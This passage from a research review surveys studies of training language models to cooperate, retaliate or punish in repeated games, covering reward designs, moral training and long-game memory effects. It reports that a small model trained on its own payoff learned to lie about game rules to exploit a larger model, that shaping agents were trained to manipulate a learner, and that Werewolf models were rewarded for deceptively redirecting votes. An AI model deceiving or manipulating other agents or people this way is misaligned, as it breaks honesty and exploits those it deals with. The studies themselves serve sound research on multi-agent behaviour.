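Duque and colleagues had shown that small networks trained this way play the prisoner's dilemma much like tit for tat. Qwen 2.5 7B learned similar behavior from the method. It cooperated with itself and with a partner that always cooperates, and it defected against one that always defects, losing only the first round.

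The table compares the three rewards in Trust-and-Split, in average earnings per round.

| Training reward | With its own kind | Against a greedy model | What the greedy model earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed payoffs | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

The reciprocating models gave up some joint earnings but lost far less to greedy partners. A greedy model also earned less against them (30.0) than a model trained on summed payoffs did (37.1).

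The figure of 41.6 is an average over eight models that Piche and colleagues trained from different random seeds. Two of the models became greedy. If those two earned the greedy score of 27.5, the other six averaged about 46. The two greedy models may also partly explain why the Advantage Alignment models earned more than their unconditionally cooperative partners (44.9 compared with 37.1).

Results were similar in Split No-Comm. Reciprocating models earned 109.8 when paired with each other, about 86 per cent of the maximum, compared with 82.5 for greedy pairs. Against greedy partners, reciprocating models earned 82.0 and their partners earned 86.5, whereas unconditional cooperators earned 68.3 and their partners earned 141.7.

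In the sample games that Piche and colleagues print, the models return to cooperation soon after the partner does. When the partner defected once in the prisoner's dilemma, the model defected once and then cooperated again. In Split No-Comm, it was greedy for two rounds before it resumed cooperating. On the norm profile, the model is a conditional cooperator that retaliates by withdrawing cooperation, which is closer to how most people play than either greed or unconditional giving.

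Prompting can partly substitute for this training. An untrained model told to play tit for tat did so in the prisoner's dilemma. In the other two games, where the prompt had to explain what counts as cooperation, it cooperated less reliably than the trained models.

### Which parts of the method matter

Piche and colleagues also removed one component at a time and trained three models for each variant. One component is a store of earlier versions of the model, which serve as partners in about half the games. The table gives average earnings when each model plays against one of the same kind.

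| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| Without earlier versions as partners | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| Without comparison within groups of games | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| Without the Advantage Alignment term | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

Only the Advantage Alignment term was essential in all three games. Playing against earlier versions prevented a collapse in Split No-Comm but made little difference elsewhere. Comparing games with the same seed mattered most in Trust-and-Split, where hidden hands and free conversation make payoffs noisy. (In the prisoner's dilemma, nothing is random except the players' choices, so grouping games by seed changes nothing.)

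The models in the last row met many earlier versions of themselves and still became greedy, which also bears on the finding by Weis and colleagues about varied partners. Earlier versions of one model may be too similar to provide the variety that random strategies do, or the result for small networks may not apply to language models.

### Training a model to exploit another

A fixed greedy partner may miss weaknesses that a more inventive opponent could find. To test for these, Piche and colleagues froze one model and trained another against it, using the second model's own payoff as its reward.

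Piche and colleagues first trained Qwen 2.5 7B against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model with about seventeen times as many parameters. In Trust-and-Split, Qwen began to exploit GPT-OSS-120B after about 50 training steps, and the gap in earnings kept growing. One of its tactics was to lie about the rules. When it held scissors against rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock and that GPT-OSS-120B should therefore ask for fewer coins. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this, and in the printed example its written reasoning dealt with the arithmetic and did not consider whether the other player might be lying. GPT-5 Nano fell for the same trick, although they ran that test only once because of its cost.

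They then froze the reciprocating models and trained new learners against them. The new learners found no way to increase their reward by exploiting these partners, and learned to cooperate. Their reward was the same self-interested one that produces greed in self-play, but their partners already retaliated against greed, which lowered the learners' reward within each game.

The two tests show that a small model can learn to deceive a much larger one when it is trained only on a reward for its own payoff. They don't show that reciprocity protects a model better than size does, because the reciprocating models had trained on this very game, while GPT-OSS-120B was playing it for the first time and could not adapt from one game to the next. GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5 Nano were also running at a low reasoning setting, and with more reasoning they might have noticed a false statement about rock, paper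 and scissors.

### Shaping a partner for one's own benefit

Taking the other player's learning into account doesn't always lead to cooperation. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) used this approach to train agents that exploit the other player. Its method, ShapeLLM, pairs two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, in a 20-round prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperate, they earn 3 each, and if both defect, they earn 1 each. If only one defects, it earns 4 and the other gets nothing.

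One copy of the model is an ordinary learner that updates after every game. The other, the shaper, updates only after five games in a row, so its reward depends partly on how its earlier play has changed the learner. The shaper's input also includes a running count of past outcomes, which reflects how the learner is changing.

When both copies were ordinary learners, they ended up defecting against each other and earned 1.00 a round each. When one was a shaper, it earned 3.96 a round, close to the maximum of 4, and the learner earned 0.10. The learner had come to cooperate with a partner that almost always defected, although it would have earned more by defecting. During training, the shaper cut its own cooperation sharply, held it steady for a while to keep the learner cooperating, and then slowly withdrew the rest. Giving an ordinary learner a count of past outcomes within each game did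 not have this effect, so the extra information alone doesn't explain the shaper's results.

With the same method, the pair cooperated almost all the time when Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6. The shaper earned 5.88 and the learner 2.86. Giving the shaper the sum of both payoffs worked less well, because the stable outcome was then for the shaper to cooperate and the learner to defect, much as models trained on summed payoffs were exploited in Trust-and-Split.

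Shaping may have led to exploitation here but to reciprocity under Advantage Alignment because the partners differed. ShapeLLM's partner was an ordinary learner that could not shape in return, whereas both players used the same method in Advantage Alignment. Weis and colleagues also found that a learner exploited a fixed adaptive partner, and that cooperation emerged only when two exploiters met. An agent that keeps learning while in use could therefore be vulnerable to any partner that plans further ahead. So far the evidence comes from one small model that chose between two single-letter moves and could not talk.

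### When the final payoff teaches too little

In longer games with more players, it may be hard to tell from a payoff which action earned it. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained models on games such as Werewolf, in which most players try to identify and vote out a few hidden enemies. Rewarding a model only for its side's win gave unstable results. In Werewolf, the average reward rose to 0.88 but ended at about 0.38.

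The model did improve steadily at one role in another game. A player in that role can win at the end by identifying a particular opponent, so the outcome depends largely on one inference. The model learned to say little during the discussion and focus on the final guess.

Rewards for specific skills worked better. Zhang and colleagues rewarded models for correctly inferring hidden roles and for moving other players' votes in the intended direction. When they trained all the players on one side with both rewards, that side's win rate in six-player Werewolf rose from about 25 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. In the nine-player version, the trained side won 72 to 96 per cent of games against nine models it had not trained against.

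In blind ratings of complete games, people scored the trained model higher for strategy and coordination. Its score for human-like play rose only from 1.64 to 2.00 out of 5, which could be chance. A model can therefore get better at a social game without playing more like a human. It can also influence other players in uncooperative ways. One of the tasks, for example, rewarded a model for turning votes away from a hidden enemy and onto someone else.

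### How far the results extend

The Advantage Alignment results for language models come from two-player games and one family of models. When Piche and colleagues trained Olmo 3 7B Instruct with the settings they had used for Qwen, all three runs broke down after about 400 steps and the model began to write malformed text. They had not adjusted the settings for Olmo, which may explain the failure. The greedy Qwen runs also had technical trouble, because the probabilities used in training drifted away from those used in play.

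Reciprocity is harder to use in larger groups, because a player who stops contributing to a public good in response to a free rider also hurts the other contributors. It could therefore lower contributions across the whole group, as it does among human conditional cooperators. There is some evidence that Advantage Alignment can work with more than two players. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) reports that in an investment simulator, it kept finding the same good solution with up to ten agents, while training on summed rewards failed to find the best joint outcome with more than two. However, those agents were not language models, and the simulator is not a public goods game.

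### Training with paid punishment

Very few studies train language models in games where players can give up some of their own payoff to punish others. *LMFPPO-UBP* (2026) notes that even with simpler learning agents, most studies fix the rules of punishment in advance instead of letting agents learn whom to punish. The closest studies of language models either change the prompt or test a model trained on something other than the game's payoffs.

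In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had groups of four different models play a ten-round public goods game with punishment, using the same return and punishment ratio as the sixteen-city experiment. Some groups played simpler games first, and Claude Opus 4.1 then wrote strategic lessons for their later prompts. The lessons lowered average earnings from 211.7 to 153.6 tokens. Groups that played the same games but received neutral advice earned 251.1, so the content of the lessons caused the drop. The lessons had taught the models to expect betrayal, which is reasonable in a three-round prisoner's dilemma but not in a longer game with punishment. Changing a model's weights might work differently, but training on short games could cause the same problem.

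Madmoun and Lahlou also let players exchange one-word messages. Contributions rose from 48 to 71 per cent, but earnings fell from 184.4 to 127.5 tokens. Since extra contributions raise a group's earnings, the loss must have come from more punishment. Rewarding models for contributing could also lead to more punishment, so training studies should report earnings as well as contributions.

*Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game* (2026) places three cooperators and three free riders in a game with paid punishment and evolves the written rules that guide each side. This is closer to training, but it does not change the models' weights.

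*Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a model trained on a collective reward, but not in this game. Researchers tested its smaller version in this game at successive training checkpoints. Without punishment, contributions peaked at 81 per cent of the endowment, fell to 31 per cent after another 50 training steps, and only partly recovered. With punishment, they stayed between 94 and 97 per cent. Teo found the opposite, that punishment lowered contributions. However, high contributions alone don't show whom the agents punished, or whether they needed to punish at all.

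In the sixteen-city game, a player trained on its own payoff gets back 0.4 tokens for each extra token that others contribute, so it recovers a token spent on punishment if others then contribute 2.5 more. A player trained on the sum of payoffs also counts the three tokens taken from the target, which brings the loss to four. The group gains 0.6 tokens for each extra token contributed, so contributions have to rise by about 6.7 tokens to make up for the punishment. A player trained on its own payoff may therefore have more reason to punish than one trained on the sum, unless it can leave the punishing to others.

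Advantage Alignment could encourage punishment more strongly, because it rewards harming others after bad rounds. With four players, S would still show only that the game had gone badly, not who was responsible. A model trained this way might learn to punish only free riders, or it might punish contributors too. To find out, researchers would need to train a model in the full game and record what each punisher and target had contributed.

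## Training models toward a chosen norm

When the reward is a payoff, the game largely determines what a model learns. A developer can instead decide how an agent should behave and train it to behave that way. There are four main ways to specify the norm:

- A utility function gives each outcome a value. The developer can then calculate the best move in a game and train the model on it.
- A moral reward scores the model's own moves while it plays.
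- A written document describes good conduct in words, and the developer uses it to write training examples and judge answers.
- A body of human choices, like the one behind Centaur, sets the norm by example.

A norm may clearly require cooperation with cooperators but not specify how to respond to a defector. Training then determines that response in ways the developer did not choose.

### A moral utility function

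Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, fine-tuned GPT-4o into two agents, one self-interested and one moral. They used a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. The moral agent maximizes

utility = (1 − κ) × A + κ × B

A is the player's expected payoff against a typical opponent. B is what the player would earn if the opponent used the same strategy, which represents Kant's idea of acting only on rules that everyone could follow. Lu and colleagues set κ, the weight on the moral part, to 0.5. For the self-interested agent, κ is zero.

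The typical opponent comes from human data. It cooperates 33 per cent of the time when moving first, 28 per cent after the other player cooperates, and 11 per cent after a defection. Take payoffs of 80 for defecting on a cooperator, 65 for mutual cooperation, 25 for mutual defection and 20 for cooperating with a defector. A player who cooperates first and then copies the other's move expects 0.28 × 65 + 0.72 × 20 = 32.6 when moving first, and 0.33 × 65 + 0.67 × 25 = 38.2 when moving second. Both positions are equally likely, so A is 35.4. Two such players would always cooperate, so B is 65 and the utility is 50.2. The same calculation for three other strategies gives:

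| Strategy | A: typical opponent | B: same strategy | Moral utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate first; copy when second | 35.4 | 65 | 50.2 |
| Always cooperate | 33.7 | 65 | 49.4 |
| Cooperate first; defect when second | 37.9 | 50 | 43.9 |
| Always defect | 37.1 | 25 | 31.1 |

The moral agent should choose the strategy in the top row, and the self-interested agent should choose the one in the third row, where A is highest.

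The top two strategies have the same B because nobody defects first when both players follow either one. The moral half of the formula therefore doesn't affect how the agent treats a defector, and the agent defects in return only because 25 is more than 20. Similarly, the agent would not pay to punish a free rider in a single round. Punishing would lower its own payoff, and the moral half would not offset that loss because there is nobody to punish when everyone contributes.

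In the sixteen-city public goods game, the formula also makes an agent with κ at 0.5 indifferent between contributing everything and contributing nothing. Contributing a token costs the player 0.6, but if all four players contribute one more token, each gains 0.6, and at this κ the two amounts cancel exactly. With a higher κ, the agent would contribute everything regardless of what others did, so it would not be a conditional cooperator.

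### How far the training carried over

Lu and colleagues trained each agent on 400 examples that varied the payoffs and included worked calculations. They then tested both agents in the same kind of game and in two others. In the trust game, an investor risks money that the other player can share or keep. In their version of the ultimatum game, refusing an offer leaves both players with a little instead of nothing. The table gives the results as percentages, alongside human results from an earlier experiment.

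| Choice | People | GPT-4o | Self-interested agent | Moral agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates when moving first | 30 | 97 | 100 | 98 |
| Cooperates after cooperation | 31 | 98 | 0 | 89 |
| Cooperates after defection | 6 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Shares in the trust game | 33 | 95 | 55 | 88 |
| Accepts an unequal split | 91 | 92 | 56 | 49 |

GPT-4o already cooperated almost every time, so moral training had little room to increase cooperation, but it made the model respond more to the payoffs. In one version, two cooperators received 45 each, while a player who defected on a cooperator received 90 and the cooperator 10, an average of 50. With these payoffs, the moral formula favors unequal outcomes, and the trained agent returned cooperation only 32 per cent of the time.

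Self-interest carried over less well to the trust game. The self-interested agent shared the money 55 per cent of the time, even though keeping it always pays more.

The ultimatum game is the study's closest test of whether agents will give up points to punish another player. If the responder refuses an 85–15 split, both players get 10, so the responder loses 5 points and the proposer loses 75. The self-interested agent refused this split every time and the moral agent 98 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for GPT-4o and 19 per cent for people. Neither utility function explains these refusals, since a self-interested player prefers 15 to 10 and, as Lu and colleagues note, a Kantian player accepts any offer. The self-interested agent always accepted a 60–40 split, so it was not refusing every offer. Training toward either norm therefore seems to have made the model more willing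 to give up points to punish unfairness, although the training game had no such option.

Lu and colleagues also had pairs of agents set prices as competing sellers for 300 rounds. The competitive price was 1.47 and the price that maximized joint profit was 1.93. When the prompt stressed long-run profit, two GPT-4o agents charged an average of 1.84, two self-interested agents 1.73 and two moral agents 1.64. When the prompt encouraged undercutting, the averages were 1.53, 1.48 and 1.44, in the same order.

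Lu and colleagues see the moral agents' low prices as consistent with Kantian preferences, but the formula predicts that a moral seller will charge more than the competitive price. It counts only the seller's own profit, and if both sellers charge the same price, each earns most at 1.93. The agents may have learned a looser idea of fairness than the formula's, or the prices may reflect something else, since there were only three runs of each pairing.

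A test on self-driving cars gives weaker evidence of transfer. It measured willingness, out of 100, to buy a car that minimizes deaths even at its passengers' expense. The moral agent scored about 66 with a family member aboard and 67 with a coworker. GPT-4o without this training scored 66 and 71, so the moral training changed little. The self-interested agent's scores moved much further, to 20 and 87.5. But with family aboard, its willingness to buy a car that always protects passengers was zero, which is hard to explain by self-interest.

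Prompting was not a good substitute for training. GPT-4o cooperated often whether Lu and colleagues described it in the prompt as self-interested or as moral.

### Rewarding moral moves

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, used reinforcement learning instead of worked examples to train Gemma 2 2B on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with two kinds of moral reward. One penalized the model for defecting on a partner who had cooperated in the previous round. The other was the sum of both players' payoffs.

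The rewards differ most when the partner defects. Under the payoffs used by Piche and colleagues, cooperating with a defector gives the pair 5 points in total, while defecting in return gives them 2, so the joint-welfare reward favors cooperating. The penalty for betrayal doesn't apply after a defection, so it favors neither response.

Models trained for joint welfare almost always cooperated, even with defectors. Those trained not to betray cooperators mostly defected on defectors, although the penalty for betraying cooperators gave them no reason to by itself. A developer who chose that penalty would thus get models that retaliate by withdrawing cooperation, without having asked for it.

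Tennant and colleagues also trained a model to play selfishly and then switched to a moral reward, which removed only part of the selfish behavior. The penalty for betraying a cooperator never applies when both players always defect, so training can change their behavior only when one of them happens to cooperate.

Some of the learned behavior transferred to four other two-player games. *MoralReason* (2025) argues that it is hard to show the model learned a general norm, because these games resemble the training game and the training was long. It also criticizes both this study and an earlier version of Lu and colleagues' study for training models on choices without regard to the reasoning behind them. That criticism does not apply to the later version of Lu and colleagues' study, whose training examples include the full calculation.

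Researchers have since tried to broaden moral training. *MoralReason* applies reinforcement learning to the reasoning itself, using moral problems outside these games. *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) proposes combining fixed moral rewards with learned reward models. Neither approach has yet produced evidence of whom a trained model would punish when punishing reduces its own payoff.

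### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

A written document can cover situations that no formula covers. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses the document to produce training data and rank answers.

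Anthropic asks Claude to be honest and considerate toward the other side in a negotiation, without representing that side's interests. Claude should be courteous to other agents that are courteous to it. It doesn't have to follow other agents' instructions, and it may treat them with suspicion if they are clearly hostile. Otherwise, Anthropic leaves Claude to judge from context how to treat them, and expects to give more detailed guidance on work with multiple agents.

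These norms make courtesy conditional, but honesty much less so. Claude should basically never lie to anyone it deals with, so it could stop cooperating with a dishonest agent but should not deceive that agent in return. One reason, which Askell and Carlsmith take from game theory, is that Claude talks to so many people that it is "in an unusually repeated game", where one lie can damage trust in later conversations.

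They generally prefer good judgment to strict rules. Exceptions include cases where the lack of a firm commitment would give others a reason to manipulate the model. Retaliation could be one of these cases, because a partner may be able to talk an agent out of a response that depends on judgment.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as a formal framework for model behavior. The *Model Spec* (2025) sets out a chain of command that determines whose instructions take priority. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe two principles for agents, added in September 2025. An agent should act only within limits its user has agreed to, including limits on cost, and should avoid irreversible actions where it can. An agent that paid to punish another would be spending its user's money to cause a loss it might not be able to undo,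 so it would presumably need the user's agreement. Withdrawing cooperation is usually easier to reverse than a punishment of this kind.

These documents describe intentions, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always act as intended. The game results are compatible with the constitution but do not show that it works. In Affonso's games, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated mostly with partners that had cooperated, but so did Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1, which were trained without Anthropic's constitution. A better test would compare versions of one model trained with and without the passages on other agents.

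### A moral setting in the prompt

A simpler approach is to explain in the prompt what is at stake morally. Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, tested this with MoralSim, a set of repeated two-player prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games. Besides a neutral version, they wrote three moral settings:

- business partners who have signed a contract to report and pool their earnings honestly
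- rival AI companies that can gain users by violating privacy
- competing manufacturers that can save money by polluting.

In the privacy version of the prisoner's dilemma, each company gets 50 of 100 new users if both respect privacy. If only one violates it, that company gets 75 and the other gets 25. If both violate it, the resulting scandal leaves them with 30 each.

Each model faced one opponent that always cooperated and another that always defected. The prompts did not state a goal. The table shows average cooperation (or the share contributed) as a percentage, and how often the model's move matched the opponent's previous one.

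| Model | Cooperation, neutral | Cooperation, moral | Matching, neutral | Matching, moral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8 | 76.3 | 44.2 | 52.7 |
| GPT-4o | 20.1 | 68.1 | 64.5 | 57.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0 | 55.8 | 76.4 | 76.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 19.9 | 48.7 | 63.7 | 55.8 |
| o3-mini | 20.1 | 46.9 | 68.1 | 55.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.8 | 30.1 | 65.2 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.6 | 22.7 | 47.7 | 56.5 |
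| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7 | 15.3 | 49.2 | 60.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.0 | 7.9 | 50.0 | 55.6 |

The moral settings increased cooperation in every model and raised the average from 17 to 41 per cent. The increase was 48 percentage points for GPT-4o but only 8 for Qwen3-235B, so a moral prompt doesn't reliably make an agent cooperate.

Cooperation also lowered the model's payoff. In some runs, a game ended early if that payoff fell below a threshold. In those runs, GPT-4o stayed above the threshold every time in the neutral version but only 54 per cent of the time in the moral versions.

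Backmann and colleagues call the cooperation rate a morality score, but a high score can also mean that a model lets itself be exploited. A player who copied the opponent would score about 50, because half of its opponents always defect. GPT-4o-mini's 76.3 means that it cooperated with defectors at least 52 per cent of the time, even if it always cooperated with cooperators. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored lower but responded most to its opponents, and the moral settings barely changed how often it matched them. (A model that always made the same move would match about half the time.)

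Whether cooperating with a defector is the moral choice depends on who retaliation would harm. Underreporting one's own earnings after a partner breaks the contract harms only that partner, but violating users' privacy because a rival did so harms more users. An agent trained to withdraw cooperation from wrongdoers would need to tell these cases apart.

### What each method does about harm

The table compares what each method does when another player defects, and what it implies about paid punishment.

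| Method | After a defection | Paid punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Moral utility function | Defects, out of self-interest | Formula opposes it in a single round, but trained agents refused unfair splits |
| Penalty for betrayal | Reward is neutral; models mostly defected | Not tested |
| Joint-welfare reward | Cooperates anyway | Favored only if it raises total payoffs; not tested |
| Anthropic's constitution | Allows suspicion of hostile agents; the rest depends on context | Not tested |
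| Human choices | Copies the people in the data | Could copy antisocial punishment too; not tested in live play |
| Advantage Alignment | Defects, then resumes cooperating | Not tested |

Fine-tuning on examples of forward-looking reasoning is another option, and the next section covers its effect on long games.

### An exploitable agent or a vengeful one

An agent that never retaliates is easy to exploit, while one that retaliates too readily can start feuds and hurt bystanders.

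The case for tolerating some exploitation is that retaliation often goes wrong. In the sixteen-city data, each punishment point aimed at free riders was associated with a gain of 0.5 tokens in contributions, and each antisocial point with a loss of 2.2. If these associations were causal, an agent's punishment would reduce the group's contributions once more than about 19 per cent of it was antisocial. This calculation ignores the tokens that punishment destroys, so the agent would need to be even more accurate to leave the group better off.

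The case for retaliation is that when an agent acting for a user is exploited, the user loses money. In Trust-and-Split, reciprocating models earned 8.7 more per round against greedy partners than models trained on summed payoffs did, but 8.3 less when each type played against its own kind. If an agent meets only greedy partners and its own kind, reciprocating therefore earns more when more than about 49 per cent of its partners are greedy.

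That calculation leaves out deterrence. Greedy play scored far lower against the reciprocating models, and new learners that trained against those models became cooperative. An agent that tolerates exploitation may therefore teach other agents to exploit. The risk is greater when many users run the same model, because a trick that works on one copy will probably work on the rest.

Most of this evidence for retaliation concerns briefly withdrawing cooperation from a single partner. It gives little support to paid punishment, and none to continuing to retaliate once the other player cooperates again. Between two agents, brief withdrawal followed by a return to cooperation seems the better norm, unless it would harm third parties.

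Groups need a more precise norm, because withdrawing cooperation affects everyone. For the sixteen-city game, a developer could write a norm that allows punishment only of players who gave less than the punisher, and only until they contribute. The norm could also limit total punishment to the amount needed to make free riding unprofitable.

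## Retaliation and recovery in long games between copies

Briefly withdrawing cooperation works as a norm only if both sides then return to cooperating. An early test suggested that a language model might never resume cooperating. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against a scripted partner that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in all the rest.

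### One defection against GPT-4

In this game, two cooperators earned 8 points each per round and two defectors earned 5 each. If only one player defected, the defector earned 10 and the cooperator 0. GPT-4 therefore finished with 90 points and its partner with 10. Had GPT-4 cooperated again from the second round, it would have earned 72 and its partner 82. Because the scripted partner kept cooperating whatever GPT-4 did, GPT-4's choices would have looked the same whether it was still retaliating or exploiting a harmless partner.

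GPT-4 cooperated in all ten rounds with a partner that never defected, although defecting would have scored higher, so the single defection does seem to have changed its behavior. But when Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 in advance that its partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in every round, which looks more like calculation than retaliation.

Changing the order and names of the options, the cover story or the units of payment made little difference, but GPT-4 began to cooperate again when told that the other player sometimes makes mistakes. People also forgive more readily when they know this. Asking GPT-4 to predict its partner's move before choosing its own had a weaker effect. In games with 195 people, this prompt slightly increased mutual cooperation but did not detectably change the people's scores.

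Results on recovery also differ in other experiments with two models. *GPT in Game Theory Experiments* (2023) reports that GPT players rarely returned to cooperation after both had defected, even when their prompts told them to care about fairness. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), two agents each chose an amount, and a larger amount reduced the other's profit. When the experimenters raised one agent's amount, the other retaliated by raising its own to 5, the competitive level. It returned to 3.75, the level that maximizes joint profit, as soon as they cut the first agent's amount to 2.5. That concession was unusually generous and came after only one round.

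### Cooperation with longer records

Ten rounds are too few to show whether retaliation dies out. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu and colleagues had copies of seven models play four games for up to 500 rounds: a prisoner's dilemma, a traveler's dilemma, a two-player trust game and a three-player public goods game with a return of 0.5. In the prompts, they gave a 99 per cent chance of another round, told the models to maximize their long-run points and asked for a written reason before each choice. The models could see between 0 and 80 past rounds, with three runs at each history length.

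The table shows how often players cooperated, in per cent, with 2 and then 80 visible rounds.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 100 → 100 | 74.0 → 53.0 | 70.3 → 35.3 | 51.2 → 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.1 → 20.6 | 43.5 → 5.2 | 42.0 → 2.7 | 28.7 → 3.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 → 100 | 75.4 → 4.0 | 92.8 → 12.6 | 92.7 → 7.3 |
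| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 → 100 | 99.8 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 50.8 → 6.9 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 100 → 100 | 82.6 → 45.8 | 99.2 → 100 | 45.0 → 2.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 96.9 → 85.3 | 74.9 → 50.3 | 25.2 → 16.6 | 37.8 → 34.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 100 → 100 | 99.2 → 97.9 | 88.9 → 8.0 | 98.0 → 98.3 |

By the study's classification, cooperation fell when models could see more past rounds in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. The size of the fall depended as much on the game as on the model. GPT-OSS-120B always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma but almost stopped contributing in the public goods game. For GPT-OSS-20B in the prisoner's dilemma, most of the fall came between three and five visible rounds, where the cooperation rate dropped from 84.9 to 36.2 per cent.

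The models usually cooperated less when they could see no earlier rounds than when they could see a few. With no history, six of the seven contributed to the public good at most 11 per cent of the time. In the trust game, GPT-OSS-120B cooperated 3 per cent of the time with no history, 99 per cent when it could see three rounds and 7 per cent when it could see eighty.

Runs with identical settings could also end very differently. With 40 visible rounds in the traveler's dilemma, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 34 per cent with a standard deviation of 47, so one run probably stayed cooperative while cooperation collapsed in the other two.

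Liu and colleagues call the other ten combinations "memory immune", but most of them provide little evidence about recovery, because a model has nothing to forgive if nobody defects. Gemma-3-12B, for example, cooperated fully in the prisoner's dilemma whenever it could see at least one past round. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had copies of the same model play 30 rounds, but reversed each choice with a probability of 10 per cent. After both players had defected, a player returned to cooperation only 9 per cent of the time. The two studies also used different prompts, so the reversed choices may not explain all of the difference between their results. Qwen2.5-Coder's public goods results are better evidence of resilience than Gemma's, because its copies occasionally kept their points and still contributed about 98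 per cent of the time.

### How one defection can last

Liu and colleagues explain the decline as a loop:

1. One player defects, perhaps only because a model's choices vary at random.
2. Another player defects in reply.
3. Both moves stay in the prompt until newer rounds push them out, and seeing them makes each player more likely to defect.
4. Any new defection joins the record and stays there for just as long.

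In the invented sequence below, player A defects by chance in round 20, B retaliates once, and both then cooperate. The last two columns show how many defections each player can see when choosing.

| Round | A | B | In view, 2 visible rounds | In view, 10 visible rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Defects | Cooperates | 0 | 0 |
| 21 | Cooperates | Defects | 1 | 1 |
| 22 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 2 | 2 |
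| 23 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| 24 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 0 | 2 |
| 31 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 0 | 1 |
| 32 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 0 | 0 |

With two visible rounds, the players need to avoid another defection only in rounds 22 and 23, but with ten they need to avoid one from round 22 to round 31. Suppose each player cooperates 90 per cent of the time while a defection is visible. The chance that both cooperate in a given round is then 0.9², or 0.81. The chance that they clear the record of defections at the first attempt is 0.81², or 66 per cent, with two visible rounds and 0.81¹⁰, or 12 per cent, with ten.

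Each new defection restarts the count. If p is the chance that both cooperate, the average wait for n such rounds in a row is

(1/pⁿ − 1) / (1 − p)

The wait is about 3 rounds for the short record and 38 for the long one. If each player cooperates only 70 per cent of the time when a defection is in view, the waits rise to about 6 and 2,500 rounds. The longer wait is five times the length of the longest games in the study.

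A long record has this effect only on players who react to any defection in it. A player who looks at the share of cooperative rounds would hardly react to one defection in ten. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) proves that some strategies based on the last n rounds can sustain full cooperation, even against an opponent with a longer memory.

The models' written reasons suggest another way for copies to get stuck. With 20 visible rounds of the public goods game, GPT-OSS-20B planned to keep its point until both other players contributed together. If all three copies follow that plan, nobody contributes first. With two visible rounds, the model reasoned that contributing might encourage the others.

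Liu and colleagues also counted words in the models' stated reasons. As the number of visible rounds rose from 2 to 80, GPT-OSS-20B's use of cooperative words such as "trust" and "mutual" fell by 57 per cent, while its use of defensive words such as "risk" and "betray" fell slightly. The models seem to have stopped planning for cooperation more than they became suspicious. However, players who are already defecting have less cooperation to write about, so the collapse in cooperation could have caused the change in wording rather than resulted from it.

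### Testing the explanation

In a stronger test, using the trust game, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds visible but replaced the older ones with invented rounds in which both players had cooperated. The table shows cooperation rates as percentages.

| Model | 2 real rounds only | 80 real rounds | 78 invented, 2 real | 70 invented, 10 real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 51.2 | 9.5 | 84.0 | 46.0 |
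| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.7 | 3.4 | 36.3 | 26.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.8 | 6.9 | 97.4 | 65.8 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 45.0 | 2.2 | 87.9 | 70.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 37.8 | 34.8 | 45.4 | 32.7 |

The length of the prompt therefore cannot be the main cause. All five models cooperated more with 78 invented rounds and two real ones than with the two real rounds alone, so a long record of cooperation helps. The benefit shrank as the prompt included more real rounds. With 40 real rounds, the cooperation rates of Gemma, GPT-OSS-20B and Llama-4-Scout were all below 14 per cent again.

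A similar test in the traveler's dilemma compared invented records of pure cooperation with ones that included defections. With two real rounds, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 42 per cent of the time after the purely cooperative record and 3 per cent after the mixed one. Llama-3.3-70B cooperated fully after both.

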